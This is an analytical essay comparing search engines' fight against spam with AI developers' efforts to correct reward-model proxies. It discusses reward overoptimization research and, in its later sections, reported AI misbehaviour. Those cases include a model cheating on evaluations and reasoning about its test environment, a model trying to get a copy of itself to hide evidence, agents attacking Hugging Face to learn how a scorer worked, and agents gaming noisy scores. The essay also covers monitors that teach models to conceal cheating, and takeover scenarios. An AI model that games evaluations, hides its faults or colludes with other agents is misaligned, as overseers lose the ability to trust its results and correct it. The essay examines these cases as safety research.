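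In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, tried to change this calculation. It required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers without leaving search, and to credit the publishers it does use with clear links. Google has nine months to comply in full. Publishers that can refuse have more bargaining power, and Google would have a stronger reason to keep the good ones willing. However, a newspaper that wants visitors may opt out, while a company that has filled its site with praise for its own product will stay in because it wants to be quoted. If many good publishers opted out, the remaining sources would be worse on average, even if Google's spam filters worked as well as before.

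### Whose goals the loop follows

A correction loop serves the goals of whoever runs it. Suppose a search company values each point of usefulness to searchers at $1 million, because useful results keep people coming back. If removing a link farm adds 3 points and costs nothing, the company will readily do it. If another repair adds the same 3 points but costs $5 million in advertising, the company would lose $2 million, so it won't make the repair, even if its engineers understand the fault perfectly. If a new rival doubles the value of keeping users, the second repair becomes worthwhile too, although neither the spam nor the engineers' skill has changed.

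The third premise of the argument from repeated correction is that correction keeps search useful. That can be true only for faults that somebody at the company had a reason to fix. The argument therefore extends to other proxies only if the corrector is both capable of fixing the proxy and harmed when it drifts from its target. The harm must also come soon enough to affect the corrector's decisions.

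## Evidence on whether search results kept tracking relevance

A search company may have the skill and motive to correct its ranking and still fall behind the people who exploit it. The argument from repeated correction claims that results stayed relevant enough to be useful, and that correction is the reason. Checking the first claim requires knowing how good the results have been, and checking the second also requires knowing how good they would have been without correction. There is little public evidence about either. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), which compares how well Google, Bing and Apple find coding advice, says that hardly any research has looked at search quality, especially over time.

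### What a good test would need

To find out whether search results about kettles improved between 2010 and 2025, researchers would have to keep the questions the same, because people might have started asking harder ones. They would need judges with no stake in the outcome to decide which pages answered each question, and they would have to repeat the test often enough to catch an exploit that lasted only a month or two. They would also need to compare the results with those of an engine that nobody had corrected.

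No public study seems to meet all four requirements. The last is the hardest to meet, because no large search company has left its ranking uncorrected for years while spammers tried to manipulate it.

### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues came closest to tracking the correction loop from outside. They turned product categories from two public lists into 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each search in August 2022 and about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking in that time.

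The results came from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages with BM25. ChatNoir searched ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages.

The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when readers click through to a shop or buy something. These links give the owner a reason to pursue high rankings instead of testing products.

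| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

Affiliate links were about 12 times as common in Google's results as in the whole ClueWeb22 collection. Most of that difference is probably harmless, because someone who searches for the best kettle wants reviews, and affiliate links tend to appear in reviews. Dividing the share of pages with affiliate links by the share that are reviews gives 0.54 for Google and 0.34 for ClueWeb22, which reduces the factor of 12 to 1.6. This adjustment is rough, because other pages can also have affiliate links and the software that identified reviews was only 79% accurate. Bing still looks worse than Google after the adjustment, at 0.71.

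The order of the results is more worrying, because higher-ranked pages tended to be longer and more repetitive and to have more affiliate links. The average number of affiliate links fell by about 0.2 with each step down Google's results, so pages in first place had nearly four more than pages in twentieth. These are averages over many thousands of pages and can't predict where any single page will rank.

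Two of the researchers also sorted the most common sites by type. They classed 4 of Google's 45 sites as spam, compared with 14 of 62 for Bing and 19 of 62 for DuckDuckGo. Only one of Google's 45 was devoted to serious product testing. When the two disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, or a review farm or spam, they chose the more favorable label.

### Losing, winning or going back and forth

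Bevendorff and colleagues set out three possible scenarios. If search engines were losing to spammers, spam should increase over the year and quality should fall. If search engines were winning, the opposite should happen. In the third, spam would repeatedly enter and leave the results as each side adjusted to the other.

They judged the third most likely. Spam sites usually disappeared quickly, especially after updates. Review farms often vanished after an update too, though sometimes only for a while. Among the pages with the most affiliate links, the number of links in Google's results dropped after the updates of September, February and April, and rose slowly again between them.

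Some changes also lasted. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start. In the last two collections, the number of affiliate links fell by only 0.07 with each position down the results, which suggests that Google had begun to demote some affiliate pages. Bing's most link-heavy pages lost almost 70% of their links between February and August 2023, though they still had many.

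But the variety of words on the pages in the results fell at all three commercial engines. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words. "The kettle is the best kettle" has four different words out of six, so it scores 0.67. They took the decline as a sign that overall quality might not have improved even where affiliate spam had been contained. However, longer texts almost always score lower on this measure, because common words keep recurring. If pages got longer during the year, their scores would have fallen even if the writing was just as good.

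### What the study can't settle

The researchers did not assess whether the pages helped people choose products. Affiliate links and repetitive text are proxies for poor quality, and they can mislead. For example, Wirecutter earns commissions from affiliate links, but the researchers cited it as an authentic review site.

ChatNoir can't show what Google would have looked like without correction either. Its results had fewer affiliate links and less spam, but nobody makes money by ranking well on ChatNoir. If millions of shoppers used it, spammers would soon work out how to exploit its BM25 ranking. It also found fewer reviews, and half of its most common sites were shops, so its cleaner results weren't necessarily more useful.

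A year is also too short to distinguish fluctuation from slow decline. If updates moved the average usefulness of the results up and down by half a point on a ten-point scale, a steady decline of a tenth of a point a year would be undetectable over twelve months, but it would add up to two points in twenty years. The study's last data collection came five days after Google began the September 2023 helpful content update, so it missed most of the effects of the update that many small publishers blame for their losses.

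Much of the press reported a decline in search quality with more certainty than the study did. 404 Media's headline was *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Gizmodo wrote that the people producing junk were winning, although it also quoted the researchers' description of a constant battle. TechRadar's *Google search might be getting worse* answered the question of whether search had declined with essentially a resounding yes, but noted that the study covered only product reviews. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* was closer to the findings, comparing the battle to Whac-A-Mole.

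The researchers are partly to blame. They write in their introduction that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game", which doesn't fit their choice of the third scenario. They also say in the abstract that most search results use affiliate marketing, but fewer than half did at every engine they tested.

No direct follow-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, and one would now be harder to carry out. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has sent altered results to suspected rank trackers since September 2026. Rank trackers collect search results automatically, as researchers also do. In the altered pages, social media sites and forums replaced some of the tracked sites. One tracking company found this in 8% of its pages, and another put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Researchers who didn't notice could mistake the alteration for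 a real increase in forum results.

### Turning spam filtering on and off

An older experiment did compare results with and without correction. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010) used ClueWeb09, an archive of about a billion web pages from early 2009. Research teams had submitted results for 50 search topics to TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, and TREC assessors had judged many of the pages for relevance.

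Cormack and colleagues became suspicious because the results were so poor. When they checked a sample of the top ten results from one of their own systems, 81% were spam. They defined spam broadly, to include junk pages unlikely to be relevant to any reasonable search.

They then built a simple filter that used only the four-character sequences that appeared on a page. It scored 500 million pages in about 48 hours on an ordinary computer. One version needed no human labels. The researchers collected the top results for 1,000 popular searches, such as "britney spears", and assumed that all of them were spam, since spammers would be likely to target those searches. They took their examples of good pages from the Open Directory.

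The strongest version combined three filters. When the researchers removed the 70% of pages it scored as most like spam, the average number of relevant pages in the top ten rose from about 2.5 to 4.2 across the 37 sets of results for the full English collection. Removing pages at random had no comparable effect. One of the researchers' simplest systems went from 0.8 relevant pages to 4.4, more than any of the 37 had without the filter. One of the few sets of results that got worse consisted entirely of Wikipedia pages, which had no spam to remove.

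The 4.2 may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the 70% cutoff after seeing how different cutoffs performed on the same topics. In another test, they avoided this problem by using 49 topics to decide how far to demote suspicious pages and testing the result on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 50 topics. The share of relevant pages in the top 30 rose from 25.7% to 39.5%.

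This is the best evidence that correction can make a large difference to relevance, because independent assessors judged the pages and only the treatment of spam changed. But the archive was a snapshot, so spammers couldn't respond. If a search engine had used this filter, spammers would have learned to avoid the sequences it used to identify spam, and the benefit would have shrunk. On the other hand, if a search engine stopped filtering, spammers would produce more spam than the archive contained, and the damage would be greater than in the experiment.

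### Searches whose results Google doubted

Google used to place a warning above some results when its systems had little confidence in their overall quality. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied these warnings in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, using 1.4 million searches that people had shared as links on social media. They ran each search on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

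| | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a low-quality warning | 0.021% | 0.015% | None |
| Searches whose results averaged 0.5 or less for site quality | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |

The site quality scores run from 0 to 1 and come from earlier research on website reliability. The average score across all searches rose from 0.782 to 0.792 over the eleven months. Only about a third of the pages Google returned for a search were still in the results at the next collection, so the results changed much more than their average quality did.

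Google's warnings about low-quality results stopped appearing in August 2024, and the researchers suspected that Google had discontinued them. Many searches that had carried a warning still returned unreliable sites, so better results don't explain the change. Among searches that had a warning in both of the first two collections, average quality fell from 0.627 to 0.619 in the third. Even before the warnings stopped, Google had missed most of the searches that seemed to deserve one. A model that the researchers trained on the warnings identified 29 to 58 times as many such searches as Google had flagged.

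Google claimed that the March 2024 core update and its earlier work together reduced low-quality, unoriginal content by 45%. The tiny change in average site quality does not necessarily contradict this, because the two figures measure different things. A reliable site, for example, can publish thousands of unoriginal pages. The share of searches with very poor results fell by about a quarter over the three collections, which suggests some improvement where it was most needed.

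The searches weren't typical of what people look for. Some came from links that sent people to misinformation, and some people had shared these links as early as 2006. Site reliability also differs from relevance, since an article from a reliable newspaper can still be on the wrong subject.

### Google's own measurements

Google has far more data than any outside researcher. It pays people to rate results, asks them to compare pages of results side by side, and tests changes on a small share of users. The 2023 figures below come from Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, and the 2016 figures from Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*.

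| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with quality raters | 130,336 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side comparisons | 18,015 | 124,942 |
| Experiments on live users | 9,800 | 16,871 |
| Changes launched | 1,653 | 4,781 |

These figures show how hard Google works on its results, but not how good the results are. Google says it launches a change only if it can show that the change helps people. But thousands of improvements a year could still leave searchers no better off if spammers cancelled them out just as fast.

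Some of the measured improvements will also be due to luck, which is the regressional version of Goodhart's law. Suppose engineers test 10,000 changes that do nothing, and one in 40 looks beneficial by chance. If they launched those, they would record 250 improvements without making search any better.

Google's strongest public claim about the outcome came from Danny Sullivan, its public liaison for Search, in Kutz's (2022) interview *Our Search Liaison on 25 years of keeping up with search*. Search Engine Roundtable quoted him as saying that Google's rating data showed the number of irrelevant results had fallen by more than 50% in seven years. 9to5Google's *Google says irrelevant Search results have decreased by 50% in recent years* noted that the company gave no further details. Without them, nobody outside Google can tell how many results improved, which is also true of the 45% figure.

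Google has good reason to measure relevance accurately, but it also optimizes its rating score. In a court filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*, Google said it set annual goals for improving its "IS score", which is based on raters' judgments. The US Department of Justice showed at the antitrust trial that Google also used these ratings to train several of its ranking systems, including RankBrain and DeepRank.

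If a made-up author biography fools the raters, the systems can learn the same mistake, and the score will then rise even though the results are no better. Testing the systems on searches they weren't trained on would show whether they had memorized particular ratings, but not whether they had learned a mistake that most raters make.

Experts at the trial also disagreed about what the score means. According to a transcript from the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), a professor testifying for Google had reported that Google led Bing by 3.9 points in March 2022, but another witness thought this was overstated. The Justice Department argued that testing on phones made Bing look worse than it was, and quoted a 2020 exhibit that described the two engines as comparable on desktop computers.

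Google can't easily keep its test searches fixed over time either. Google (2008) said it received many millions of searches every day that it had never seen before and would never see again. A fixed sample would slowly stop representing what people wanted, but a new sample each year could make the results look worse just because the new searches were harder.

### What searchers say

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) has surveyed people about search engines for more than two decades. According to Search Engine Land's *Survey*, Google scored 86 out of 100 in 2008 and 2009, fell to a low of 75 in 2022, and recovered to 80 in 2023 and 81 in 2024. The fall wasn't steady; Quality Digest's *ACSI Study* (2010) reported that the combined score for search engines and portals dropped 7% in a single year, mostly because of Google.

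The latest rise may have little to do with search. Americans' satisfaction with products in general also rose slightly, from 76.7 to 77.9 between the second quarters of 2023 and 2024, according to national scores published by Claes Fornell, a specialist in customer satisfaction. The fall since 2009 is much larger, but the scores don't measure relevance alone. ACSI's *Search Engines and Information* shows that the survey also covers factors such as loading speed, privacy and the number of advertisements. Someone annoyed by advertisements might give Google a lower score even if the unpaid results were excellent.

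In a more recent but weaker source, a survey by the marketing agency Market My Market, people rated how likely it was that Google had the best results of any search engine. The average fell from 7.78 out of 10 in 2021 to 6.90 in 2026. Because the question compares Google with other engines, the rating could fall even if Google improved but its rivals improved more.

Satisfaction also depends on what people expect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Despite Criticism, Google Says Search Results Are Better & Are More Relevant* reports that Sullivan told a critic that Google was showing more relevant results but people's expectations were probably higher. This is plausible, but Google could use it to explain away any fall in satisfaction. Researchers could test it by showing people old and new results for the same question without saying which were which.

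Searchers can also overrate results, since they can't see which better pages are missing. The court found that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing revenue, so people's continued use of Google doesn't prove that the results are good.

### Without correction

Even perfect records of past results wouldn't show what correction achieved, because they don't include the results people would have seen without it. Let A be the average usefulness of the results people saw, B the average usefulness of the best pages on the web, and C what A would have been if nobody had corrected the ranking. The tracking gap is B − A, and the benefit of correction is A − C. The invented figures below use the same ten-point scale as before.

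| | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| B, the best pages on the web | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| A, the results people saw | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| C, the results if correction had stopped in 2010 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

In this example, Google's results improved, as it says, with A rising by 0.5. They also fell further short of what it could have shown, as its critics say, with the gap doubling from 1.0 to 2.0 as the web grew and the best pages got better. Correction worked too, since the results would have been 4 points worse without it. People who had come across some of the better pages elsewhere might be less satisfied than in 2010, despite the improvement.

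C could also be close to A, if most searches were never worth a spammer's time.

Google could try to estimate C by switching off its spam defenses for a small group of users. But spammers wouldn't create new pages to reach 0.1% of searchers, so the test would miss much of the damage. Switching the defenses off for everyone would give a better estimate but do unacceptable harm. Google's decision to stop applying its site reputation penalties in Europe covers only one policy, but it may be more informative than the small test because Europe is a large enough market for site owners to respond.

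### A verdict by type of search

Results for well-known facts and company websites seem to track relevance well. In Scientific American's *What Search Engine Should You Use?*, the search researcher Dirk Lewandowski says that for most queries, it doesn't matter which engine people use. Agreement between engines doesn't prove that they are right, but people can quickly tell whether they have reached the website they wanted. This is better evidence that search stayed useful than that correction kept it useful, because these queries often have a single right answer and there is little money to be made by promoting a wrong one.

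Product reviews provide the clearest evidence of both the effects and the limits of correction. Google's updates repeatedly removed spam and probably kept its results better than Bing's, but low-quality commercial pages kept coming back. The gap between search rankings and relevance seems to have stayed within bounds from 2022 to 2023 without closing. Its size is unknown because nobody judged how useful the pages were.

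The evidence is too weak to show whether results for health searches kept tracking relevance. The study of optimized health pages found only a hint that pages that seem less expert can rank higher, and it didn't follow the results over time.

Many searches for conspiracy theories and other subjects with few reliable pages returned unreliable sites throughout the study of Google's warnings, and the warnings disappeared before the results improved much. Reordering results can help only a little if hardly anyone has published a good page on the subject.

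There is almost no public evidence on whether results stayed relevant for rare searches and long questions, which are hard to study because few people repeat them. All the detailed studies of results ended by September 2024, before AI answers appeared on most Google searches, so they don't show how well those answers match what searchers need.

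## How AI optimizers differ from search optimizers

The fourth premise of the argument from repeated correction is that the conditions that made correction work in search also hold, or can be made to hold, for AI systems trained on proxies. This premise could be false even if correction kept search useful for 20 years.

A developer can't measure a language model's helpfulness directly, so they use a score from a second network, the reward model, as a proxy. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score higher. Like SEO firms, the training process keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the answers more helpful.

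The trained model may also become an optimizer itself. Once it can predict how its work will be scored, it may try to raise the score in ways that never came up in training.

### Editing the optimizer

Google can demote a spammer's site, but it can't change what the spammer knows or wants. An AI developer can copy a model, test it on thousands of cases, examine its internal calculations and retrain it.

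Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rely on this difference in their essay "AI is easy to control". In a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to improve its score) would detect such plans and make them less likely. In a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, one of them adds that the argument covers any AI that developers align by adjusting its internals rather than by using "carrot-and-stick incentives". Search companies can use only incentives of this kind.

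*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a network's weights is very different from understanding what happens inside it, and that research toward that understanding is slow. Gradient descent also optimizes only the score. If a reward model scores flattering answers higher than correct ones, training will make the AI more flattering.

Retraining works well on measurable faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and hiding uncertainty. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw.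 The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI tried to provoke the fault in conversation.

That is much faster than in search, where some sites demoted in September 2023 began to recover only in August 2024. Combining several measures helped here too. The agents' score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

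Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are proxies and that they didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their agents also need a benchmark to start from, so they can't repair a fault nobody has noticed.

### Starting without a motive

People who run link farms want money before they build a page, but a neural network has no such goal when training begins, so its developer doesn't start with an opponent.

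But an incentive can create the motive, as the bounty on rat tails did in Hanoi. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company trains a model that understands its own training very well. In that scenario, while humans are in control, the model gets the most reward by appearing safe at all times and secretly manipulating people. This assumes that training produces a model that pursues reward. Developers can at least test for such a motive as it develops, which a search company can't do with spammers.

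Optimization can also go wrong when nothing involved has a motive.

### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In one project, OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers beat those from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

Researchers measure how much optimization this involves with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each answer is before and after selection. For best-of-n sampling,

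KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where the logarithm is natural and the unit is called a nat. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.

This can backfire. Suppose a model's answers about descaling kettles are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in usefulness, and the reward model rates 999 out of 1,000 correctly. The remaining answer is worthless, but the reward model gives it a 20.

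| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | Chance that they include a worthless one | Average usefulness of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Choosing the answer with the highest reward score from ten almost doubles average usefulness, but choosing from 10,000 nearly always picks a worthless answer. If the developer repairs the reward model so that it overrates only one answer in 100,000, the answer chosen from 10,000 has an average usefulness of 9.0, but the average falls to 3.7 when choosing from 100,000. Making the error a hundred times rarer only allows a hundred times as many answers before usefulness falls in the same way.

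Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized against each proxy and checked the results with the large model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score (the large model's) followed

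R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, or 7.4 times the KL. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

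Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. This is mild evidence against the claim in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* that a more powerful AI would find smaller loopholes, but both models were tiny by today's standards.

Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. A developer can stop training when further optimization starts to do harm, whereas a search company can't make every site owner stop optimizing. But it is difficult to know when to stop, because a developer has to keep collecting human judgments, while the researchers could get the true score from a large model.

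### How much data a proxy needs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization even in methods that leave out the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They assume that the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The largest possible gain in average quality is then roughly

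σ√(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the KL in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. If p is 1, then 1,000 comparisons support about 6.9 nats of optimization. Doubling the largest gain means multiplying log M by four, which takes a trillion comparisons.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score rose with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies.

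The theory assumes that somebody chose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Under that assumption, each improvement needs much more data than the last, which seems to leave little hope for correction. In a correction loop, however, engineers look at the answers the optimizer found and label those. In the kettle example, labeling the worthless answer as bad could help more than thousands of labels on ordinary answers. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work.

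### Why the largest errors matter most

When usefulness and noise both follow normal distributions, a higher score always means higher expected usefulness. Gao and colleagues therefore point out that something else must have made the true scores fall in their experiments.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the answer can depend on how often the proxy's error is very large, which is called the tail of the error. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of G, and examine how M and G are related among the options with the highest M.

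| Goal and error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Both normal | The correlation falls toward zero, but very slowly |
| Bounded goal, exponential error | The expected goal stops improving |
| Bounded goal, power-law error | The correlation turns negative, and the expected goal falls |

When errors follow a power law, large ones aren't much rarer than moderate ones. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, doubling the size of an error makes it only about 5.7 times as rare, whatever its starting size. If the goal is bounded, the highest scores then come from huge errors instead of good options.

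A proxy can correlate strongly with the goal overall and still fail this way. By their rough rule for errors of this kind, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for choosing about the top half of the options. Best-of-100 sampling chooses roughly the top 1%, which requires a correlation of 0.99995 to be safe.

Errors can also be larger for some options than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth 10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20, with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 90% of the time, because the estimates for the bad actions have larger errors.

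Two of the more durable repairs in search limited the largest errors. BM25 capped how much repeated words could add to a document's score, and another repair removed link farms' baseline scores. AI developers could similarly cap how much any one feature of an answer adds to its reward, if they can identify the feature.

Recent papers disagree about how common the harmful case is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that a broad class of methods like best-of-n inevitably improve results at first and then make them worse. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found the same pattern when a proxy's errors were heavy-tailed, even with a KL penalty, because rare but enormous errors add little to the KL. But *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows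 that selection can keep helping if most of the highest-scoring answers are correct. A developer would need to know which case applies, but a small test may contain none of the errors that matter.

### A million attempts against one score

AI optimizers can also make many more attempts than search optimizers before anyone corrects the score. Aouad and colleagues tested each proxy on 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions, more than a million in all. A site owner who tested one change a day would need nearly 2,900 years to make as many attempts.

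A million site owners could make a million attempts in a day, but each has to pay for the attempt and wait for Google to revisit the page, and has little reason to share the result with competitors. A training process immediately uses the results of all its attempts.

An AI developer can pause training, correct the reward model and continue, whereas Google can't pause SEO while it fixes a ranking signal. This helps only if the developer notices the problem and is willing to pause.

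### When evaluators can't judge the work

Someone who opens a keyword-stuffed page can usually see that it's bad. AI systems increasingly do work that is much harder to check.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in the same set-up.

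| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimate changes by a factor of at least 24 depending on how METR treats the cheating it caught. Any cheating it missed would have raised even the lowest figure. METR didn't regard any of the three as robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

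These were software tasks, where a test can often show whether a program works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do safety research, where experts often have to judge the results. It argues that such research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. The developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next system safe.

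The best response is to let AI do the parts of the work that people can check, as Chen and colleagues did. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might give it a higher score. This deliberately exploits the noise behind regressional Goodhart's law. No method that involved cheating became the final result for any fault.

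The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the researchers' monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and their judge may have shared some blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more reward-seeking agent could manipulate the evaluation.

### Penalties that reward concealment

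Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and a monitor catches it on 80. The developer penalizes the model for those 80 and trains it again. If the model stops cheating on those 80 tasks, it still cheats on the other 20. If it instead learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses, it still cheats on all 100. The monitor detects no cheating in either case.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

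Search has this problem too, because detecting regular link farms encourages spammers to build irregular ones. But spam has to attract visitors to make money, so it eventually shows up in the results. A model's hidden fault might have no visible effect until a situation triggers it.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some evidence out of training. METR praised OpenAI for not penalizing what models write in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering. Without that penalty, training is less likely to teach a model to disguise its intentions there. Google lost a similar check in 2011, when it began to rank results partly by data on the sites users had blocked, which had earlier served as evidence that Panda worked.

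Developers also need to find out why a fault arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes.

### Rivals and copies

Site owners compete for a limited number of places in the rankings, so one site's trick takes visitors from other sites and gives their owners a reason to complain. Spammers form alliances, but a member who gains too little may leave. Spammers are also about as capable as the engineers they try to fool, so an engineer who sees a link farm can work out what it does.

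AI agents may have more reason to cooperate than search optimizers do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents communicated with each other during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

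Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. One agent's success didn't lower another's score, unlike in search, where only one page can come first. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

Developers could keep agents apart more reliably or reward them for reporting each other, but the reports would then be another proxy to game. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. People can still understand these tricks when somebody points them out, but they may not be able to read enough to find them. More capable systems could also use tricks that people can't understand.

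### Failures that nobody can undo

If Google ranks a bad page about kettles first today, it can replace the page tomorrow, and most searchers will have lost only a few minutes. Engineers can therefore learn from each failure without much harm to searchers.

Some AI failures could be permanent, such as a system taking control away from people and keeping it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the central problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophic options the first time it really has them, and developers can't safely test this directly. They can use simulations, but METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, so good behavior in a simulation may not carry over to real situations.

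The strongest reply is that smaller failures will probably come first. The Hugging Face attack was a serious warning to developers, and people could study it and respond. But it happened during a test and still harmed a real company, so the testing wasn't safe enough. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal opinion, but the argument from correction depends on getting enough warnings.

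### The fourth premise, restated

The premise is too broad as it stands. A more defensible version is that repeated correction can keep an AI system's proxy close to its target if five conditions hold:

1. Somebody can tell good results from bad ones, using some evidence that plays no part in training.
2. Developers limit optimization between corrections to what the proxy can withstand, including its rarest and largest errors.
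3. Repairs remove the cause of a fault and don't just teach the system to hide it.
4. Whoever runs the system loses enough from a fault, and soon enough, to have a reason to fix it.
5. Early failures are mild enough to recover from.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that developers can meet the first condition for faults that have good benchmarks, at least in small models. Nobody has shown that they can meet it for work that people struggle to judge. Developers have partial control over the second and third conditions, because they can stop training and withhold evidence from the training process, but METR's results show how hard it is to confirm that these conditions have been met. The fourth depends on competition, law and the developer's finances, as it does in search. Search companies have rarely had to worry about the fifth, so their record offers little guidance on how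 to meet it.
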